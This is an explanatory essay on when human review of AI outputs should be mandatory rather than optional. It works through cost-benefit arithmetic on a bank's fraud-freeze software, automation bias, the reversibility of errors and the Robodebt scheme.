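# When human review of AI outputs should be mandatory rather than optional

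## What does it mean for human review to be mandatory or optional?

Human review of an AI output means that a person examines the output and has the power to change or stop it. Banks, benefit offices, hospitals and employers now use AI systems to recommend or make decisions, and each has to decide when a person should review them. Review is mandatory when no output takes effect until a person approves it, an arrangement also called a review gate. Review is optional when the output takes effect unless someone asks or pays for a human check. An organisation can also choose selective review, where a rule sends some outputs to a person and lets the rest through, or full automation, where nobody checks individual outputs.

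### Five arrangements at one bank

A bank might use software to watch payments and recommend which accounts to freeze for suspected fraud. The software can miss a fraudulent payment or flag a legitimate one. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor, uses the second error as its example of misclassification. The bank can involve people in this process in five ways.

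| Arrangement | Who decides that a review happens | Who pays for it | Who waits | Who bears a wrong freeze that slips through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every freeze (mandatory review) | The bank, or a law that binds it, in advance | The bank, on every case | The bank and any victim of real fraud, while the case sits in a queue | The customer, although a reviewer approved the freeze |
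| A person sees only some freezes (selective review) | Whoever writes the bank's sorting rule | The bank, on the cases the rule picks | The bank and any fraud victim, in the picked cases only | Mostly customers whose cases the rule let through |
| The customer may ask for a review afterwards (optional review) | The customer | The bank pays the reviewer; the customer spends time and effort | The customer, with the account already frozen | Customers who never ask, or who ask and lose |
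| The customer may pay for a human service (optional review) | The customer who can afford it | That customer | Paying customers briefly, the others for as long as the freeze lasts | Mostly customers who did not pay |
| Nobody checks individual cases (full automation) | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody waits for a reviewer | The customer, until the bank notices a pattern |

Mandatory review takes up a reviewer's time at the bank on every recommendation, and while a case waits, a thief can go on emptying the account. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes mandatory review that Nevada planned for unemployment claims. Software would read hearing transcripts and evidence and recommend approving, denying or modifying a claim, and at least one human referee would review each recommendation. The referee would sign the decision if they agreed, and otherwise revise it, after which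 the agency would investigate the discrepancy. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. That leaves little time for review, and disagreeing with the software takes more work than agreeing.

Under selective review, the bank might require a person to check any freeze on an account that receives wages. Whoever writes that rule decides which customers' freezes get a second look for errors. Even a bank that reviews every freeze is selective in one respect, because its reviewers see only the accounts that the software flagged. They can catch wrongful freezes but not fraud that the software missed.

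If the bank freezes an account first and lets the customer ask for a review afterwards, the customer has to learn that the account is frozen, find out whom to ask, and make their case while their card doesn't work. The bank spends no reviewer time on customers who give up, including those with a valid complaint. If the review is a paid service, only customers who pay get it. Levesque (2024) calls this sort of exception "analog privilege" and describes it in legal services, where the well-off get premium human representation, and in content moderation, where a select few get human review.

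### When the person acts, and on what

Even full automation involves people. Somebody picked the data used to train the fraud software, and somebody set the score above which it recommends a freeze. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, a law review article on decisions by the state, makes this point about machine learning in general and concludes that a right to "some human involvement" would be empty, since every system already meets it. He argues that people are really asking for a person to act after the machine has classified a particular individual.

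A reviewer can prevent the harm by acting before the freeze takes effect, but afterwards can only end it and perhaps compensate for it. For that reason, the European Union briefing calls the period before an output takes effect the "critical window". By the briefing's standard, oversight is meaningful when it improves decisions and is not a formality, and the reviewer needs both the training to judge an output and the authority to override it.

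A bank can also monitor the system as a whole. Suppose an auditor samples last month's freezes, finds that the software keeps mistaking seasonal workers' first pay for laundered money, and has the engineers correct it. The correction helps every seasonal worker next spring, but not the one who missed the rent last month. Reviewing single outputs can have the opposite problem. A reviewer may release one seasonal worker's pay after another, but if nobody tells the engineers, the software will keep making the same mistake.

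### Stakes, reversibility and the reviewer's own errors

Stakes are the size of the loss if a wrong output takes effect, whoever bears it. Wrongly freezing a savings account with forty pounds in it is a nuisance, but wrongly freezing a builder's business account the day before payday can leave a dozen people without wages. Reversibility is how fully, how quickly and at what cost the bank can undo the effects. The bank can lift the freeze with a few keystrokes, but the wages will still have been late, and a bricklayer who quit over the delay may not come back.

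Two more terms, catch rate and wrong override, describe the reviewer's performance. Suppose the software recommends 100 freezes and 10 of them are wrong (the figures are invented). A reviewer who corrects 6 of the 10 has a catch rate of 60%. The same reviewer also releases 3 accounts that thieves really were using. Each release is a wrong override, meaning a change that makes a correct output wrong. The bank ends up with 7 errors instead of 10, because the reviewer missed 4 and introduced 3. If the reviewer had caught only 2, the total would have been 11, which is worse than having no review. Counting errors this way treats freezing a builder's account by mistake as no better or worse than releasing an account to a thief, so a proper comparison has to weigh the harm from each kind of error and include the cost of the reviewer's time.

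Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, lowers the catch rate. At the extreme, the reviewer approves everything. The European Union briefing treats a process as equivalent to an automated one if the operator accepts outputs mainly because a machine produced them. Data protection lawyers use a related term, "solely automated decision", for a decision with no meaningful human involvement.

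### Levels of automation and the ironies of supervising them

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Such a vehicle may have to act on its own for short periods while a person on the surface watches and occasionally intervenes. The report is best known for its scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person makes all the decisions. At level 2 the computer offers options, at 3 it narrows them, and at 4 it suggests one action, which the person is free to ignore. At level 5 the computer carries out its choice only if the person approves, which is mandatory review. At level 6 it tells the person its choice in advance and goes ahead unless they stop it. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first. It always tells the person afterwards at level 7, does so on request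 at 8, and does so at 9 and 10 only if it decides to.

The scale has only one dimension, which implies that more automation always means less human control. In 2000 Sheridan and two co-authors instead divided a task into four stages, which are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. This division fits the bank better, because software that gathers the payments, analyses them and lists suspects has done a good part of the deciding before the reviewer sees the list.

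Reviewers may also lose the ability to do the job. Bainbridge (1983) raised this problem for process plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation*. She observed that designers regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate what they can and leave the operator with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. Usually that means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But skills fade without use, and people retrieve knowledge well only if they retrieve it often, so the operator is out of practice just when a failure calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge also reported a worry that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which the next generation would not have. A bank's fraud team has the same problem. An investigator who spent ten years building cases from raw statements can tell an odd payroll run from laundering,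 but a recruit who has only ever approved recommendations may have no way to learn the difference.

Bainbridge pointed out that the company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that it is doing the job well. When the computer considers more factors, and does so faster, than a person can, the operator can judge only in a general way whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, giving them practice on a simulator. She expected the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, to require the most operator training. Baxter,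 Rooksby and colleagues (2012) revisited these ironies three decades later in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, when society had become highly dependent on complex technology.

Not all of this applies to the bank. Bainbridge drew on experiments showing that nobody can keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. A fraud reviewer works through a queue of cases that each need an answer, which is tedious in a different way. Unlike the plant operator, the reviewer may also be able to phone the customer and learn a fact that the software never had, and then no longer has to outperform the software using the same evidence.

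### Fewer errors, or a human whatever the accuracy?

People give two reasons for requiring a human. One is that a person will reduce the number of errors, which is true only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce by wrongly overriding the machine. The other is that some decisions call for a human decision-maker however accurate the machine is. The second reason matters to people. Huq recounts that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, under community pressure, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human choices, which had a far lower hit rate. Shany (2023) examines the right to a human decision as a possible new human right, using the grounds on which earlier new rights were recognized: moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support.

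Huq tests four possible grounds for such a right and rejects each as a general basis for it. He considers only the state, which can take away liberty or income, so his argument doesn't cover a private bank, even where the same reasoning would apply.

His first candidate, accuracy, reduces to the question about errors. He reads the evidence as showing that machines often make fewer mistakes overall on tasks that either a person or a machine can do.

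Huq next considers the individual's interests in taking part and in giving reasons. He discusses the hard case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official looked into it and found the error. Huq replies that a rule has to be judged by all the cases it affects. Probation officers who overrode a statistical risk tool made its predictions less accurate. After the US Supreme Court loosened federal sentencing guidelines in 2005, sentences for similar cases varied more from judge to judge, and in some jurisdictions the gap almost doubled. Allowing appeals only for people the machine turned down would not single out cases like Taylor's either, because wealth, knowledge or social class may be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the case. As for dignity,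 a hurried hearing before an official who dislikes you can be more humiliating than a decision made by software.

His third group of arguments concerns the state's duty to give people reasons and treat them as individuals. He notes that officials often act without giving reasons, as when police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that an algorithm's designers build their reasons into it. He thinks group statistics are acceptable for predictions, such as those used in bail decisions. He is less comfortable with using them to blame someone for a past act, because a penalty that doesn't depend on what the person did won't deter anyone. A fraud freeze is hard to classify because it is partly a prediction about the next payment and partly an accusation about the last one.

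The fourth foundation is the effect on society, including the power that automation gives to governments and large companies. Huq shares this concern but doubts that scattered individuals asserting a right would do much about it. He would rather give people a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", backed by audits of the whole system. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* and adds that many people already prefer automated service. He cites eBay's automated dispute tool, whose users are more inclined to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. He thinks people may one day demand a right to a machine's decision. But a preference for automation in disputes over online purchases is little evidence that people would want it when they could lose a housing benefit.

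Solove and Matsumi (2023) take the opposite side in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They dispute the premise that people decide so badly that machines must be an improvement, and argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq partly concedes this, since he would keep machines away from decisions that have an ethical component and from those where there is nothing measurable to predict. How much his conclusion permits therefore depends on how many decisions about people count as ethical. If cutting off a family's housing support is one of them, his exception covers many of the decisions he meant to let machines make.

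Kaminski and Urban's *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to advance and system-wide controls. Taylor's case supports this position better than Huq allows. Huq's evidence on overrides comes largely from officials second-guessing predictions of people's behavior, with little to check them against. The official who helped Taylor was correcting factual errors in a record, which a person with the file can do. Better calibration of the system the following year would not have gotten her housing when she needed it.

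## When does checking every output cost less than the errors it prevents?

An organisation pays for a review whether or not the output is wrong, so reviewing everything makes financial sense only if the errors that reviewers remove would have cost more than the reviewing. The comparison depends on five quantities: the chance p that an output is wrong, the loss L if a wrong output takes effect, the cost c of reviewing one output, the catch rate d, and the rate f of wrong overrides, meaning the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. The cost c includes losses from delay as well as the reviewer's time, such as money that a thief takes while an account freeze waits for approval.

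### The rule, and a bank with invented numbers

Without review, the average loss per output is p·L. With review, every output costs c. The reviewer misses some wrong outputs, a share p·(1 − d) of the total, and these still cause the loss L. The reviewer also spoils a share (1 − p)·f of all outputs, and for now each of these costs L too. The average cost with review is

c + p·(1 − d)·L + (1 − p)·f·L

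Review pays when this is smaller than p·L. Taking p·(1 − d)·L from both sides leaves the rule:

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·L

The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review plus the damage from the reviewer's own mistakes. Solving for L gives a break-even loss of c ÷ (p·d − (1 − p)·f). If the denominator is zero or negative, the reviewer adds at least as many errors as they remove, so review isn't worth its cost however large L is.

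In an invented example, a bank's software recommends 10,000 freezes, of which 2% are wrong. A reviewer who costs $4 per case catches 60% of the wrong freezes but wrongly releases 0.5% of the correct ones. The reviewer therefore catches 120 of the 200 wrong freezes, misses 80, and releases 49 of the 9,800 correct ones. The bank ends up with 129 errors instead of 200, having spent $40,000 to avoid 71 errors, or about $563 each. Review saves money if the average error costs more than that. At $1,000 per error, the net saving is $3.10 per output.

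That gain is fragile. Holding the other figures steady and L at $1,000 where it isn't the one being changed, review stops paying at these points:

| Quantity | Bank's figure | Review stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an output is wrong (p) | 2% | below about 1.49% |
| Catch rate (d) | 60% | below about 44.5% |
| Rate of wrong overrides (f) | 0.5% | above about 0.82% |
| Cost of a review (c) | $4 | above $7.10 |
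| Loss from an error (L) | $1,000 | below about $563 |

If the software improves until only 1% of its freezes are wrong, review loses $2.95 per output, and the break-even loss rises from $563 to about $3,810, because the reviewer has half as many errors to catch but about as many correct outputs to spoil. Below an error rate of about 0.83%, this reviewer would do more harm than good even if the review were free.

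Assigning the same cost to both kinds of error was a simplification. If a wrongful freeze costs $1,000 but releasing an account to a thief costs $3,000, review loses $6.70 per output because the 49 wrong releases are more expensive. With wrongful freezes at $1,000, review breaks even when a wrong release costs about $1,633. A bank could let reviewers delay a release until they have phoned the customer, which raises c but lowers f.

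The answer also depends on whose losses go into L. Suppose a wrongful freeze costs the customer $900 and the bank only $100 in complaints and staff time. If the bank counts only its own losses, each $4 review saves it an average of 71 cents, so it drops the review. If it counted the customer's losses too, the review would be worth keeping. An organisation that pays for reviews but doesn't bear most of the losses from errors will review too little by this rule, which is a reason for somebody else to make review mandatory.

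### The same rule for reading invoices

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, reaches the rule from another direction. The subject is software that reads invoices and bank statements, where a slip can turn 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. Lonkar replaces the catch rate and the override rate with a single number, r, the chance that a figure is still wrong after review. If a figure has a probability q of being correct, accepting it costs (1 − q)·L on average and reviewing it costs c + r·L. Review pays when

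q < 1 − r − c/L

Substituting q = 1 − p and r = p·(1 − d) + (1 − p)·f turns this into the bank's rule. The bank's r is 1.29%, because 129 errors remain in every 10,000 outputs after review. At L = $1,000, review is worth its cost when an output has less than a 98.31% chance of being right. The software's outputs have a 98% chance, so reviewing them is worth the cost by a small margin.

A single residual rate is convenient because an auditor only has to count the outputs that are wrong after review, but r falls as the software improves and reviewers have fewer errors to miss. A bank that measured r once and treated it as fixed would stop reviewing when the software's error rate dropped below 1.69%, although review costs less than the errors it prevents until the rate reaches 1.49%. Lonkar also recommends recording separately the errors that reviewers correct, the errors they accept and the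 correct outputs they change. The bank can use these records to calculate d and f, and then recalculate r after each improvement.

Lonkar concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every kind of output. The same date matters little in a search index but a great deal when it sets a filing deadline. L depends on how an output is used, so a bank can't work it out from the software alone. L is also smaller when the bank can quickly undo an error.

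### Deming's rule: inspect everything or nothing

Factories faced this choice with parts from suppliers. In *Out of the Crisis*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed an all-or-none rule. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains it with worked examples. The factory divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. It should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above that ratio and none if the share is below it. In the bank's symbols, inspection saves money when p > c/L, which is the expected-loss rule with a perfect catch rate and no wrong overrides.

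A television maker was testing every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost 30 cents and repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing every circuit would save money only if more than 1% were defective. The actual rate was 15 in 100,000, so the company was wasting nearly 30 cents per circuit, or $17.76 on a set with 60 of them. In a department store, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so checking every transaction would save money if more than one in 2,000 was wrong. The actual rate was one in 1,000, so the store should check them all.

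Under Deming's conditions, inspecting only a fraction of the parts is never the cheapest choice. If nothing distinguishes one part from the next, each inspection has the same expected gain or loss, so the factory does best by inspecting every part if it expects a gain and none if it expects a loss. For a stream of similar AI outputs, either reviewing all of them or reviewing none can therefore be right. The bank in the example gains $3.10 per output by reviewing everything and only $1.55 by reviewing a random half.

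The rule assumes that the parts are all of one kind and that the factory has spares to replace bad ones. It also assumes that the factory tests the finished product, and that a bad part always makes that test fail and a good part never does. The supplier's process must be in statistical control, meaning the defect rate varies only by chance around a steady average. The costs are calculated as if inspection catches every bad part.

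AI outputs don't fit most of these assumptions well. A bank has no final test that exposes every wrongful freeze before the customer suffers. A new version of the software can change the error rate overnight. Human inspection isn't perfect either. In the department store example, with errors in one transaction per 1,000 and a $500 correction cost, a checker who finds only half the mistakes saves an average of 25 cents per transaction, exactly what the check costs. A few wrong overrides would make checking cost more than it saves.

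A bank can also tell a wage account from a dormant savings account. If it can sort its cases by risk, it can weigh the cost of checking each group against the cost of the errors that checking would prevent. Checking every output may be worthwhile in one group but not in another, and the sensible policy for the bank as a whole is then selective review.

SPC for Excel stresses that even under Deming's "no inspection" policy, the factory must still inspect enough to know that the supplier's process remains under control. Unlike a review gate, these samples are meant to show when the factory's policy is out of date. Baudin (2017) describes a similar common practice, where a factory accepts shipments from trusted suppliers without inspection and checks every unit from new or doubtful ones until things improve.

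Emmanuel Papadakis, who supervised inspection technology in a manufacturing department, compared Deming's rule with several real cases and found that full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. Each process was supposed to improve until inspection could stop, but in several cases that didn't happen over a long period, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. A company that requires human review of a new AI system's outputs "for the first few months" should budget for the possibility that the review will have to continue indefinitely.

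### Checking against doing the work yourself

Even when reviewing every output is better than reviewing none, doing the work by hand may be better still. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) counts the burden on a worker of running the AI, checking its output, and redoing the work whenever the check finds an error. Suppose, with invented figures, that a report takes 30 minutes by hand. The AI takes one minute of the worker's time, checking takes five, and one report in ten needs a full redo, which adds three minutes on average. The total is nine minutes. If a proper check takes 28 minutes, the total is 32, and writing the report by hand is faster.

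Ahuja (2026) argues in *The Checking Problem* that this review ratio, the cost of checking an output relative to the cost of producing it, decides whether a tool is worth using in a regulated firm. Copying fixed fields out of a fund document is slow, but comparing a field with the page takes a moment, so the tool is worth using even if a person checks everything. But to check a judgement about how to classify a client, the reviewer may have to read the same papers and apply the same rule, and by then has practically made the decision.

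How much a person must check also matters. Ahuja ran six document tasks on four AI models and scored 5,093 pieces of output. When the tool gave no indication of its confidence, a reviewer had to check everything because there was no basis for skipping any of it. When the tool had to cite its source and state its confidence, a reviewer had to check 49% to meet a target of no more than 1% of output wrong after review. Having the tool check its own work cut the share to 44% but took 2.3 times as long as the plain version.

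The confidence cut-off was set on half of the cases and tested on the other half. The 49% version met the error target in 17 of 20 set-ups and the self-checking version in 16. A difference of one set-up in 20 is too small to justify treating the self-checking version as the one that failed, as Ahuja does. The study calculated how much a reviewer would have to check but didn't time any reviewers, so it supports the argument about the ratio only indirectly.

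*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports that experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. A person who reviews every output can therefore be at most about 3.7 times faster than one who works alone, even if the AI is instant and never wrong. Making the AI's work quicker to check can raise this limit, but making the AI faster or more accurate can't. OpenAI's announcement described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure leaves out the time spent on review.

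*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that as automation gets cheaper relative to checking, companies have a growing incentive to deploy AI without checking it and let hidden risks build up. More computing power and accumulated knowledge make tasks cheaper to automate, while checking depends on scarce experts and on feedback that may arrive late. The model assumes these cost trends, and a tool that makes evidence easier to inspect would weaken the effect. But a reviewer's salary won't fall just because AI has become cheaper, so review will look like a growing share of the total cost.

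### How thorough should a check be?

A reviewer can glance at an output or spend an hour on it, so the cost and catch rate of a review vary, though the discussion so far has treated both as fixed. Lijo treats checking as a search for an error that may not be there. The reviewer is most likely to find it in the first minutes, and less likely with each further minute.

In this model, let k be the average time needed to find an error that is present, R the time to repair it, and L the time it costs later if nobody finds it. After t minutes of checking, a share p·e^(−t/k) of drafts still contains an unfound error. One more minute finds about 1/k of those, and each find saves L − R. The reviewer should stop when the expected saving from another minute equals one minute, which happens when the share of drafts with unfound errors has fallen to

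k ÷ (L − R)

If k is 5 minutes, R is 10 and L is 600, the stopping point is an error rate of about 0.85%, below which drafts aren't worth checking. Each draft is worth about 4 minutes of checking if the tool is wrong 2% of the time, and about 12 minutes if it is wrong 10% of the time.

Surprisingly, a reviewer who checks by this formula lets 0.85% of drafts through with an error whether the tool is wrong 2% or 10% of the time. The better tool saves checking time, but quality improves only once the tool is so accurate that the reviewer stops checking altogether. The exact result depends on the assumed search pattern, and error rates varied somewhat in Lijo's simulations with other patterns.

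Overestimating a tool's accuracy wastes more time than underestimating it. With the same figures and a tool that is wrong more than about 8.5% of the time, a reviewer who thinks it is ten times more accurate than it is saves about 12 minutes per draft at first, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors come back. A reviewer who is ten times too suspicious loses only 7 minutes. When nobody is sure how accurate a tool is, erring towards more checking therefore wastes less time.

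Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers. Each reviewer received a brief with nine figures from company filings and could look up the sources one line at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. When told the true error rate, the reviewers checked either nothing or everything in 96% of cases, and they switched near that threshold. In a separate test, a single lookup caught about a third of the errors Lijo had planted, so the reviewers missed some benefit from partial checking. When reviewers were told that 3% of drafts were wrong but the true rate was 30%, 29 of 40 checked nothing, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. None of the briefs did when reviewers were told the correct rate. The reviewers were all copies of one AI model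 with the time values written into its instructions, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a tired person would behave.

A thorough check can also be wasted when it comes at the wrong point in a series of AI steps. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models a pipeline in which a step can inherit an error from the previous step or make a new one. Checking a step's input removes only inherited errors. If most failures arise inside the step, even a perfect input check achieves little, and the money is better spent on checking the output. A stricter check is worth buying only if its extra cost is less than the extra losses it prevents.

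### Where the arithmetic can mislead

The most basic difficulty is that nobody knows p. The bank can't calculate it from its reviewers' corrections. In the example, their log would list 169 changes, 49 of them mistaken, and omit the 80 errors they missed. A second, independent review of a random sample would give a better estimate.

A short record without errors is weaker evidence than it seems. Lonkar calculates that it takes about 2,995 consecutive error-free cases to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.1%. For the bank's break-even rate of 1.49%, the same formula gives 200 cases. Software with a true error rate of 1% doesn't need this reviewer, but it would have only about a 13% chance of passing that test. The bank would need a larger sample and a test that tolerates a few errors. Until it has them, reviewing every output limits the damage and, when combined with an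 independent audit, provides the evidence for stopping review.

The quantities also affect one another. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets, so more accurate output can cost more to verify. Suppose the bank's error rate falls to 1.5%. With a 60% catch rate, review still gains 8 cents per output, but if the rarer errors also lower the catch rate to 45%, it loses $2.18 per output. A reviewer who saves the bank money this year may therefore stop doing so as the software improves. Volume also matters. In another example from the paper, AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, and harmful approvals still rise by half.

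Some losses, such as Catherine Taylor's lost housing assistance, have no agreed price, but people can still judge whether the loss is worse than the cost of preventing it. The bank's review costs $563 per error avoided, and people who can't agree on the price of a lost home can probably agree that it is worse than losing $563. Lijo applies this method to an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 worked faster on a task the model handled badly, but gave more wrong answers. The time saved outweighed the extra errors only if someone could catch and undo each one using less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time. The method helps less when the break-even figure falls within the range people disagree about, or when people object to having a machine decide at all.

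A rare catastrophe can make up most of the average loss without appearing in the bank's records. Suppose that 9,999 of every 10,000 wrongful freezes cost $200 each, and the other ruins a company and costs $10 million. The average is about $1,200, so review pays. But a bank that has made 200 wrongful freezes has a 98% chance of never having seen a ruinous one, in which case it would estimate the average at $200 and stop reviewing. Using the average also treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion as equal to a certain loss of $1,000, which makes no sense for a bank that couldn't survive losing $1 billion.

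Lonkar proposes setting a separate limit for each kind of critical error and allowing automatic processing only if the software meets all of them. A single weighted score can hide critical failures. If the critical item carries a fifth of the weight, software that always fails it but is perfect elsewhere scores 80%, ahead of software that scores 70% on everything. A bank can use Lonkar's limits to decide when to stop requiring review, but they don't make reviewers any better at catching the catastrophic errors that review is meant to prevent.

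Finally, errors can share a cause. If an update makes the software treat seasonal workers' first pay as laundered money, it may freeze a thousand accounts in a morning. This can do much more harm than a thousand separate mistakes, because the phone lines jam and whole crews go unpaid together. A reviewer who doesn't recognise seasonal pay will approve all thousand freezes, so the 60% catch rate, an average over ordinary cases, doesn't apply that morning. One who does recognise it may need only three or four cases to see the pattern and have the engineers switch the update off, which prevents hundreds of wrongful freezes. A calculation that counts only the errors a reviewer corrects one at a time leaves out most of that benefit.

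## How much does it matter whether an error can be undone?

At the bank in the running example, review pays only if the average error costs more than $563. That cost depends as much on what happens after the mistake as on the mistake itself. If the bank lifts a wrongful freeze the same afternoon, the customer loses very little, but if the freeze lasts a month, they may lose their home.

### Five parts of reversibility

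To undo an error, somebody must notice it soon enough and have the power to reverse the decision, and the organisation must be able and willing to restore the earlier state. Some harm may remain even then. People often call a decision reversible because somebody has the power to reverse it, even though the other conditions may not be met.

| Wrong output | Who notices? | How soon? | Can anyone restore the earlier state? | Cost of undoing it | Harm that remains |
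|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on an honest customer's account | The customer, when a card fails | Hours or days | Yes, the bank lifts the freeze | Some staff time | Late rent or wages, and what follows from them |
| Payment released to a thief | The customer, from a statement | Days or weeks | Only if the bank can still trace the money | An investigation | Often most of the money |
| Job application that software wrongly rejects | Usually nobody | Perhaps never | Only until the employer fills the job | A phone call | The lost job |
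| Customer record deleted by mistake | Staff, when they next need it | Hours to months | Yes, until the backup expires | An engineer's time | Anything entered since the last backup |

The rejected job application would be the easiest of these errors to undo, but it is the least likely to be undone. The applicant doesn't know that the software misread their work history, and the employer never meets the person it turned away. Neither notices the error, so in practice it is permanent. People tend to complain when software takes something away from them but may not when it withholds something they never had, so an organisation that uses complaints to count its errors will miss many of the second kind.

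Correcting a record doesn't always restore a person's situation, as with the builder's late wages. Canada's federal government grades automated decision systems partly by how reversible their effects are. Such a grade is reliable only if its assumptions about who will notice an error, and when, are correct.

### Putting reversibility into the loss figure

The bank can build these parts into L, the average loss from a wrong output. Let u be the chance that someone reverses the error in time, h the harm per day until then, t the number of days to discovery, R the cost of undoing the error, and P the permanent loss if nobody reverses it in time. Then

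L = u·(h·t + R) + (1 − u)·P

Suppose a wrongful freeze costs the customer $20 a day, takes 10 days to discover and costs $50 to undo, for a total of $250. In one case in ten, the correction comes too late and the customer permanently loses $5,000 instead. (These figures are invented, like the bank's others.) The average loss is 0.9 × $250 + 0.1 × $5,000, or $725. That is above the $563 threshold, so reviewing every freeze saves the bank and its customers about $1.15 per freeze.

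Now suppose the bank texts customers as soon as it freezes their accounts, and this raises u to 0.99. L falls to about $298, even if discovery still takes 10 days on average. Review would then cost $1.89 more per freeze than it saves, so there would be no financial case for a gate. Review breaks even when u is about 0.934.

Most of the original $725 comes from the one case in ten that nobody corrects in time. Making the correction free would lower L only to $680. If u stayed at 0.9, discovering errors after one day instead of ten would lower L to $563, almost exactly the break-even point. But faster discovery would probably also raise u. If a freeze has a 1% chance each day of causing a permanent loss, u is about 0.90 after ten days and 0.99 after one. Discovery within a day would then lower L to about $119.

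The formula is too optimistic because it treats a timely reversal as a complete one. A customer who gets their account back in time to keep their home may still have a late payment on their credit record. With u at 0.99, leftover harm averaging $269 per corrected freeze would bring L back up to the threshold. Daily harm also varies. A frozen account may be a nuisance for a week and a disaster on the day the rent is due, so the average time to discovery can hide the most harmful cases.

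A reviewer's wrong release may also be harder to undo than a wrongful freeze, because a thief can take the money within minutes. If each wrongful freeze costs $725, review costs more than it saves once a wrong release costs more than about $959.

### Why waiting can be worth its cost

In the 1970s, economists worked out why irreversible choices call for extra caution, even from people who don't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. An owner who builds now can't restore the wilderness after learning that it was worth more, whereas waiting a year keeps both choices open. Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, independently reached a similar result, showing that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too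 often. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives.

For example, suppose that acting now has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of permanently losing 50. On average, acting now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Waiting lowers the payoff by 1 but reveals which outcome would follow, so the decision-maker can act only when the outcome would be good. That is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 on average. Someone who calculated only the first figure would act now and give up half the expected value of waiting.

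If someone could undo the mistake at a loss of 2, acting now would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8, and waiting would no longer be better. Learning the truth first would avoid an average loss of only 0.2, but it would reduce the payoff by 1. Waiting would be better again only if undoing the mistake meant a loss of more than 10.

Requiring review is a way of waiting for more information, but a reviewer seldom uncovers everything. If the reviewer stops a share d of the harmful actions and none of the good ones, waiting is worth 3 + 5d, which is better than acting at once only if d is above 20%. A reviewer who sees only what the software saw, and has no time to look further, could fall short of even that low rate. The organisation would then lose time and learn almost nothing.

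Waiting can do permanent damage too. A stroke patient loses brain tissue while waiting for a second opinion on a scan. In the small example, if the delay halved the possible gain from 10 to 5, waiting would be worth 3.5 and acting immediately would be better, even with the risk of losing 50. So irreversibility alone doesn't justify mandatory review. The organisation has to compare the permanent harm from acting wrongly with the permanent harm from acting late, and consider how much the reviewer is likely to learn during the delay.

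### Does a right of appeal make a decision reversible?

The right to appeal an automated decision does not ensure that errors are undone quickly. Automated systems in Australia and Michigan wrongly accused people of taking benefits they weren't entitled to, and the errors lasted for years even though people could appeal.

The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, searched for overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the official inquiry, the scheme relied heavily on income averaging. The software spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year, although entitlement depended on their earnings in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. Averaging gives them A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights, so they appear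 to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while unemployed. To clear themselves, people often had to find payslips from years before.

Some people did appeal and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many first-tier tribunal decisions ruled against income averaging while the scheme continued. The tribunal didn't publish those decisions, and they didn't bind the government in other cases, so a successful appeal cancelled one person's debt but left the method in use. Heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019.

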